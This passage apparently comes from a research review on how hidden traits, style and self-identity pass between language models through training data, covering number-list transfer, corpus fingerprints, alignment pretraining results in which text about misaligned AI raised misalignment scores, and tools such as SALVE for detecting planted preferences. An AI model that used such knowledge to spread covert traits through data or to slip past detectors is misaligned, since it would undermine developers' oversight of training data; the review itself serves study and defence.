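Later models also write for the web, which could spread a trait further or dilute it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tests the simplest case, a chain in which each model learns from the one before. Hidden traits that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. Real web text doesn't come from a single chain of models, so traits would probably fade faster there.

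### Unfiltered text and random starting weights

Experimenters remove every mention of the trait from the training text, but nobody does this for the web. A model that has a preference for owls will sometimes praise them in its web text, and a model trained on that text can learn the preference directly from the praise. Traits are therefore more likely to pass through unfiltered text than through filtered text, though a hidden signal is less likely to be the cause.

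The student's random starting weights probably hinder hidden transfer at first. An untrained network has no learned link between numbers and animals, so a shift in number frequencies can't convey anything about owls to it. In the number-list experiments with Pythia checkpoints, students from the first half of pretraining acquired little of the teacher's preference, which is consistent with this explanation. The theorem about shared starting weights doesn't apply here either.

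But a student trained from scratch also learns its associations from the corpus. If the same model writes both the unusual numbers and the praise of owls, the student may learn to associate them, whereas a pretrained student in a laboratory never sees them together. Any such association would grow stronger as pretraining went on, and text seen late might have the most effect.

Researchers could test how much dilution a trait can survive by pretraining pairs of small networks on human text mixed with a teacher's filtered text, varying the teacher's share from 1% to 50%. Both networks in a pair would start from the same random weights, but only one network's teacher would have the trait. Tang and colleagues pretrained new Pythia models at this scale, but on ordinary text.

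### Inherited style

The evidence is strongest for style. Youssef Mansour and Reinhard Heckel, in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, measured how well a classifier can recognise a pretraining corpus from the text of models trained on it. They used three public models, each pretrained on a different collection of web text:

| Model | Collection | Training tokens |
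|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | RefinedWeb | 1.5 trillion |
| DCLM-7B | DCLM-Baseline | 2.5 trillion |
| FineWeb-Edu-1.8B | FineWeb-Edu | 350 billion |

A classifier trained only on the collections themselves identified the source of a passage 89.76% of the time. Each model then wrote 8,192 texts, starting from a single token. The classifier matched these to the right collection 89.15% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Training preserved almost everything that made the collections recognisable.

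These models did not start from a teacher's weights, so the result applies directly to pretraining from scratch. However, the collections consist of ordinary web pages, so the test shows that models pick up the regularities of their corpus, not specifically that another model's fingerprint survives in a mixture. Some of the regularities were also obvious, such as the frequent blank lines between sentences in DCLM-Baseline and the mostly educational and scientific text in FineWeb-Edu.

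Model-written text already seems to have changed the style of the web. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026 and Oxford commas rose by 63%. A model that learns these frequencies will write a little more like its predecessors, even if people who have adopted the same habits wrote some of the pages.

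### Openly described dispositions

Experiments also suggest that pretraining text can pass on dispositions it openly describes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised them. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The researchers deliberately increased the share of such documents, so the effect of the web's natural mixture could be much smaller.

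Pretraining can also teach a model to associate a style with a particular author. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, Ziqian Zhong (2026) fine-tuned nine base models on 1,000 everyday questions with answers from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with all model and company names removed. When asked who it was, OLMo-3-32B answered that it was Claude 52.8% of the time after training on Sonnet 4's text, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers to the same questions.

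The effect was larger in base models with more recent training data, and Pythia, the oldest, showed no effect for GPT-4o. Zhong suggests that newer corpora contain more model-written text, from which a base model learns Claude's style and its name. Fine-tuning on the style would then also make the model more likely to use the name. When another model rewrote Sonnet's answers in "caveman" language, the effect almost disappeared in two of three student models.

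A Qwen3.5 student claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of its answers, but kept Qwen's positions on sensitive questions about China rather than adopting Claude's. The test was small, with one training run per setting, and Qwen's post-training may have fixed its positions too firmly for light fine-tuning to change.

Exposure alone may also have little effect. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model through four trillion tokens of pretraining data that included conversations with assistants. These conversations were supposed to teach the model to make certain statements about itself, but its tendency to make them did not change. Zhong saw more transfer in larger models, so this model's small size may partly explain the result.

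The evidence that models pick up hidden traits from web text written by other models is indirect. Number lists can carry weak preferences between models with different initializations, and the web contains enough text for weak signals to matter. But no result has yet shown this transfer in a model pretrained from scratch.

### What attribution tools can tell a developer

Detectors can estimate how much of a corpus is model-written if the developer corrects for the detectors' errors on similar text, but they are less reliable for single pages. Classifiers that identify model families can then suggest which laboratories' models wrote the flagged pages, though they often confuse smaller laboratories with larger ones.

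A developer can also use a finished model's output to estimate the mix of sources in its training data. Mansour and Heckel tested this on two models with known training data, one pretrained on four kinds of text and the other on seven. They had each model generate 2,048 random texts and counted how many a classifier assigned to each source. The counts roughly matched the true proportions, except that the classifier mistook some general web text for C4, a collection drawn from the same archive. The method can't use a single passage to distinguish two corpora that mix the same sources in different proportions.

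Resemblance between two models is hard to interpret. Mansour and Heckel found that a small classifier could not distinguish DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's on one popular set of prompts, with an error rate of 48.7%. A stronger classifier still made errors 30% of the time, but both classifiers did better on two other sets. This suggests that DeepSeek trained on GPT-4o's answers to the first set, but doesn't show whether those answers came from the web or from deliberate distillation.

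A style classifier can also point to the wrong model. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* (2026) fine-tuned student models on text in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini imitated one another. According to a classifier, the students' writing moved 10.6 percentage points towards the imitated model. But when the students said which model they were, they still favoured the one that had written the text, and claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 points. Something in the text that the style classifier didn't capture was affecting the students' behaviour.

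Finding a hidden trait requires a different kind of tool, such as Hu and colleagues' prompt-search method, SALVE. In their dilution test, SALVE began to identify the teacher's favourite animal at about the same mixtures where the student's preference began to rise. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, identifying the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. A developer who finds no trait this way therefore has only weak evidence that the data contains none.
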